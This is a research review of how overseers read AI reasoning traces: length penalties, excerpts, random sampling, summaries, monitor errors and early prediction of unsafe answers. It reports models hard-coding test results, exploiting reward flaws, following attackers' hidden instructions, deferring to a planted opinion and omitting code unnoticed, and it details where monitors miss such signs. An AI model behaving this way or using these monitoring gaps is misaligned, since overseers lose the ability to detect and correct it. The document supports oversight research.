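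Length penalties can teach a model to take shortcuts. The two researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the errors. Before training, it recited each word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After training with a length penalty, it was right in 84%, and in half of the failures it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no error. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. A reader can still see from the trace that the model checked paragraphs and not words.

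A coding test was less reassuring. The model had to move one function out of a class and return the whole program. On two of the tasks, the most heavily compressed version often wrote the new function correctly but then stopped copying the rest of the class. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed a change, the model completed the task as well as before, so it was leaving out only text it would have copied unchanged. But a judge model that read the traces could not detect the omissions.

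We don't yet know how length penalties affect the traces of agents. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered SHADE-Arena, a set of long tasks in which a model pursues a hidden objective alongside its assigned one, but even the 32-billion-parameter models they tried could not complete the tasks reliably enough to measure.

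## How much of a trace an overseer has to read

An overseer can keep a long trace intact, read only part of it, and go back to the rest if something later looks wrong. How much the overseer can safely skip depends on why they are reading.

The overseer may want to check the answer, check the derivation, or find out whether an improper influence or intention lay behind the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for looking for influences and intentions, and reports that models often state outright in their traces that they are exploiting a flaw in their reward, manipulating data or following an attacker's hidden instructions. A trace can also give evidence of bad goals before the model acts on them.

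Suppose the prompt about the hall with 39 broken seats included a professor's opinion, and the trace had a ninth step. The table shows how much three of the steps help with each purpose.

| Text in the trace | Checking the answer | Checking the derivation | Looking for an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: 17 times 24 is 408. | A calculator does the same job | Needed | No evidence |
| Step 7: a second way to reach 369 | Not needed if the first way is sound | A useful cross-check | No evidence |
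| Step 9: The professor said 369 too, so that settles it. | No help | No help | The only evidence |

Step 9 comes after the settling point by every measure, so an early-exit rule or a length penalty would tend to remove it. Step 9 gives the overseer a reason to rerun the question without the professor's opinion, though it doesn't prove that her opinion changed the answer.

### What an excerpt can lose

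Information theory puts a limit on what any reader can learn from a trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the trace, $O$ for the output and $Y$ for the property that the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Their ideal monitor knows exactly how likely each output is after a given trace, and how likely each output is to have the property. If $\delta$ is the accuracy this monitor gains from reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

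$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

Here $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has the prompt.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs cheat. In 60 of those 100 cases, the trace includes a line about hard-coding the expected results, and no honest program's trace does. Without the traces, the best strategy is to guess "honest" every time, which is right 90% of the time. With them, an ideal monitor is right 96% of the time, so $\delta$ is 6 points. The mutual information is about 0.16, so the bound allows a gain of up to 57 points. The bound is too loose to estimate the gain, but it shows that a trace with no information about the property can't help any reader predict that property.

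A standard result, the data-processing inequality, extends this to excerpts and summaries. If $f(Z)$ is anything made from the trace alone, such as its first half, a random sample or a summary, then

$$I(Y; f(Z)\mid X) \le I(Y; Z\mid X)$$

The two sides are equal only if the rest of the trace adds no information about $Y$ for someone who has the prompt and the excerpt. In the example, a one-word note recording whether the trace mentions hard-coding keeps all of the trace's information about cheating, so its reader is still right 96% of the time. If an excerpt omits the line about hard-coding, the reader's accuracy falls back to 90%. The note would be useless to someone checking how the program works.

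Anwar and colleagues assume that the property an overseer checks for depends only on the prompt and the output. Under that assumption, if an excerpt lets an ideal reader predict the output as well as the whole trace does, the unread text adds nothing about the property. It would therefore not help the overseer detect a cheating program. Predicting the output as well as the whole trace does is a stricter condition than an early settling point, because a model can settle on one of four options long before it settles on every line of a program.

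That assumption doesn't cover influences. Two rollouts with the same prompt can both answer 369 even though the professor's opinion produced the answer in only one of them. An overseer looking for an influence therefore can't rely on the settling point to show where the useful text ends.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a trace has 40 chunks, $k$ of which contain a sign of what the overseer is looking for, and the overseer reads $r$ chunks at random. The chance of missing every sign is

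$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{40-k}{r} \Big/ \binom{40}{r}$$

An overseer that reads 10 of the 40 chunks has a 75% chance of missing a sign that appears in only one chunk. If the sign appears in four chunks, the overseer misses it only when all four are among the 30 unread chunks, which happens with probability (30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37), or 30%.

Suppose the answer settled at chunk 16, so the redundant share is 60%. The table compares reading random samples with reading everything up to that point. Each cell gives the chance of missing the sign.

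| Where the sign is | 10 random chunks | 16 random chunks | First 16 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk, equally likely to be anywhere | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Four chunks, scattered at random | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Four chunks, all before the settling point | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Four chunks, all after the settling point | 30% | 12% | 100% |

If signs are equally likely to appear anywhere in a trace, reading up to the point where the answer settles works as well as reading the same number of random chunks. Any difference depends on whether the signs cluster early or late. In the sycophancy tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, even the shortest traces began by describing the user, which favours reading from the start. But after length training, one of their models more often presented a medical cue as agreeing with its own conclusion, and such a remark is likely to come late.

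An overseer has to read 38 of the 40 chunks to reduce the chance of missing a sign that appears in only one chunk to 5%. If the sign appears in four chunks, reading 21 is enough. Sampling is a poor way to rule out a sign in one important trace, but it works well for finding out what a model tends to do. If 20 traces each contain a sign in one chunk, an overseer who reads a random quarter of each trace misses all 20 signs only 0.3% of the time.

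### Why a limited reader may do better with less

All of this assumes that the overseer recognises every sign it reads and never sees one that isn't there. Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into an "information gap", which is the error in predicting the output from a trace, and an "elicitation error", which is the error in judging the monitored property even when the output is known. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, and give the example of misleading rationalisations distracting a monitor.

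More text gives a limited reader more chances to make these errors. Suppose a reader notices a real sign 90% of the time, mistakes some harmless chunks for signs, and flags the trace if any chunk looks suspicious. The table gives this reader's g-mean², which is the detection rate times the share of clean traces left unflagged.

| Harmless chunks mistaken for signs | Chunks with a real sign | Score from 10 random chunks | Score from all 40 |
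|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 3% | 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

At an error rate of 1% per chunk, reading all 40 chunks works better than skipping three-quarters of them. At 3%, skipping works better, because a reader who goes through every chunk flags 70% of clean traces. The flagging rule causes this loss rather than the extra text, since a reader who required stronger evidence from longer traces would avoid it.

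Real monitors raise many false alarms. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, planted eight kinds of misleading cue in questions for six open-weight models. They measured oversensitivity by multiplying the share of responses the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer. The result reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B. This product equals the true share of false alarms only if the monitor is equally likely to flag a response whether or not the model kept its answer, so the figure is approximate. The monitor also missed fewer cases when models wrote longer explanations, so extra text can help even an oversensitive monitor.

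People have trouble with long traces too. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to find errors in traces called them too long, repetitive and badly structured. They found it especially hard to connect premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself or branched off. An excerpt without the self-corrections would be easier to read, but it might leave out evidence that the model was uncertain.

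### Right answers with faulty derivations

An overseer who checks only the answer may assume that a right answer has a sound derivation behind it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using synthetic school-level maths problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps, and then gave them harder problems.

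| Operations needed | Accuracy | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with errors visible only by comparison with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

The last column covers the invalid traces that led to right answers. In these traces, the arithmetic is correct and the model defines every symbol before using it. But a step might use the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee, and still give the right result because the two numbers happen to be equal. An overseer who doesn't have the problem can't detect this, even by reading the whole trace.

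Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying these rates to frontier models. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time, so a wrong derivation can reach the right answer by luck more easily than on most tests.

They also trained a model on traces taken from unrelated problems. It answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, although none of its traces was valid for the problem it was answering. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88%. So on the easier problems, a trace can play no part in producing the answer, and reading all of it would then tell an overseer nothing about how the model reached its answer.

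The best evidence for frontier models comes from physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The solutions are numbered steps that the models wrote on request, not their hidden traces. Physicists labelled about three-quarters of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author then settled the disagreements.

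Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it on a path it later dropped. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic errors that didn't affect the requested answer. Only two had a fault in the argument that supported the answer. In one, the model was asked whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. It correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity.

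Faults that undermined the argument for a right answer were therefore rare, at about 1%, but the monitors were poor at finding errors of any kind. Eight models that read the full solutions without knowing the right answer missed, on average, 38% of the solutions that contained an error and named the exact step in 26%. Giving them the right answer cut the misses to 17%, but nearly all the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where a monitor only has to compare two results. For right answers with a false step, detection changed by −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3. A rule that only compared the final answer with the reference would have scored higher overall than the average monitor that had the reference, but it would have found no faulty derivations behind right answers.

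Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the monitors a false reference that matched the solution's wrong answer. The monitors' flag rate on these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly without a reference. With the false reference, the monitors passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

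An overseer who already believes the answer is right reads the derivation less critically. Seeing that the model settled on its answer early could have the same effect, if the overseer takes this as a sign that the model was sure and skims the rest.

### Predicting an unsafe answer from part of a trace

An overseer may want to stop a harmful response before the model writes it. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open-weight models that had been trained further on reasoning but not on safety. They cut off each reasoning trace after each sentence in turn, had the model respond from that point, and recorded whether the response was safe.

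A linear probe on the model's activations outperformed the predictors that read the text. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on one of three test sets. The F1 score combines the share of safe responses the predictor finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct.

| Predictor | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | 52.1 |
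| Linear probe on the activations | 69.1 |

The wording of a trace could mislead a reader in either direction. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave the instructions anyway. Seven computer science students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 traces. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as trace length.

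The probe's score rose roughly linearly, from about 50 before the trace to between 75 and 80 at its end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half the trace for a reliable prediction. Their result doesn't show that a person or model reading the text could also stop halfway, because a probe can make a prediction from the activations before the text supports it, as with answers to exam questions.

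Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, put the decision even earlier in four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. A probe on the first token of the trace told eventual refusals from compliant responses with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut traces at several points and sampled eight responses from each opening. If $q$ is the share of refusals, they measured disagreement as the average of

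$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. If every opening had the same split, that would mean at least 95% of responses going the same way.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace, but this measure alone can't show that. The responses appear to come straight after the cut, and a model that always refused at that point and always complied at the end would also score 0. The sentences where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance are better evidence. About 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of sampled responses already went one way, so a late sentence such as "but this could be dangerous" is weak evidence that the model is still deciding.

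Whether a model will refuse is a narrow question with two possible answers. Predicting the answer early gives an overseer little information about why the model complied, or whether it planned something the response doesn't reveal.

### Readers of cut and summarised traces

The clearest test of these reading strategies would give the same reader the same trace in full, in part and in summary. Some experiments come close, but they mostly had readers identify or check answers. Boppana and colleagues had a monitor read traces up to a given point, and Zhai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read cut traces, in both cases to find the model's answer. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which readers used summaries and traces to predict whether an answer was right. How much the extra text helped depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it also had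 the prompt.

*Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, tested people instead of monitors. It had 559 participants solve ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. One group saw only a model's answer, one saw the full trace before the answer, and one saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. The summary group solved the problems about as well as the answer-only group. The participants were asked to solve problems with a model's help, though, not to look for misconduct.

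Summaries matter most for closed models, whose developers may show a summary instead of the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a provider's summary can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but leaves testing this to future work. In the hall example, an accurate summary might read "The model multiplied, subtracted and confirmed the result by a second method" without mentioning the professor.

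An overseer could also skip the trace and read only the final response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* estimates that this would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledges a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the trace nor the response acknowledged it, so reading the full trace wouldn't have helped.

An overseer can also have the model write a shorter trace that keeps more of what a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty and had a judge model score its traces from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the output and whether a person could follow them. The length penalty lowered the average score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output recovered 56%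 of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. So what a trace keeps matters as well as its length. But the judge scored only the reasoning behind the output, and a trace could score 4 without mentioning an improper influence.

### Choosing a reading order

People start reading a trace in different places and miss different things as a result. In *When the Chain Breaks*, some participants started with the model's plan, some went to the key assumptions and results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

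| Reading order | Most likely to find | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start only | How the model understood the request, and its first plan | Later corrections, and cues that the model mentions after reaching its answer |
| End only | The answer and its final justification | Abandoned answers, and admissions made along the way |
| Random chunks | Anything the trace repeats | Isolated remarks, and errors in how steps connect |
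| Cheap full pass, then close reading | Signs that are easy to recognise from the wording | Anything that the cheap reader doesn't recognise |

A reader who knows the right answer will naturally start from the end, but may then locate an error in the wrong place. In the physics experiment, monitors flagged a step after the first false one in 21% of faulty solutions when they didn't know the answer and in 35% when they did. The rate rose partly because monitors flagged more solutions when they knew the answer. But late flags also rose as a share of all flags on faulty solutions, from about 34% to 42%, perhaps because monitors worked backwards from the conclusion.

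Reading random chunks is an especially weak way to check a derivation. To find a step that uses the wrong quantity, the reader may also need the step that defines that quantity. A reader who picks 10 of 40 chunks at random sees both steps only about 6% of the time.

In a cheap full pass, a small model reads every chunk and selects some for a stronger model or a person to read closely. Suppose it selects 80% of the chunks that contain a sign and 5% of the others. In a 40-chunk trace with one such chunk, the close reader gets about three chunks on average and sees the sign 80% of the time, compared with 25% if it read 10 random chunks. If the small model costs a twentieth as much per chunk as the close reader, the whole procedure costs about as much as reading five chunks closely.

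The arrangement depends on the cheap reader recognising the sign. A faulty derivation is much harder to recognise than a remark about hard-coding test results, and the weaker monitors in the physics experiment struggled when they read without the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, so it would have passed almost everything on to the close reader. Qwen-2.5-72B flagged only 30%, but it missed two-thirds of the solutions with errors. Even the best of the eight monitors, Claude Fable 5, missed 27% of the flawed solutions.

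*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* warns that monitors scoring each step separately may reward fluent text written after the model has committed to an answer, instead of the computation that determined it. If a low-compute monitor averages its scores over the trace, 30 fluent steps that confirm the answer can outweigh one doubtful step before them.

The first reader's verdict could also sway the close reader. Monitors that received a false reference answer abandoned more than half of the errors they had already located, and a "no problems found" verdict might have a similar effect. It would be safer to give the close reader the prompt and the selected chunks, and to withhold the first reader's verdict until the close reader has reached one.
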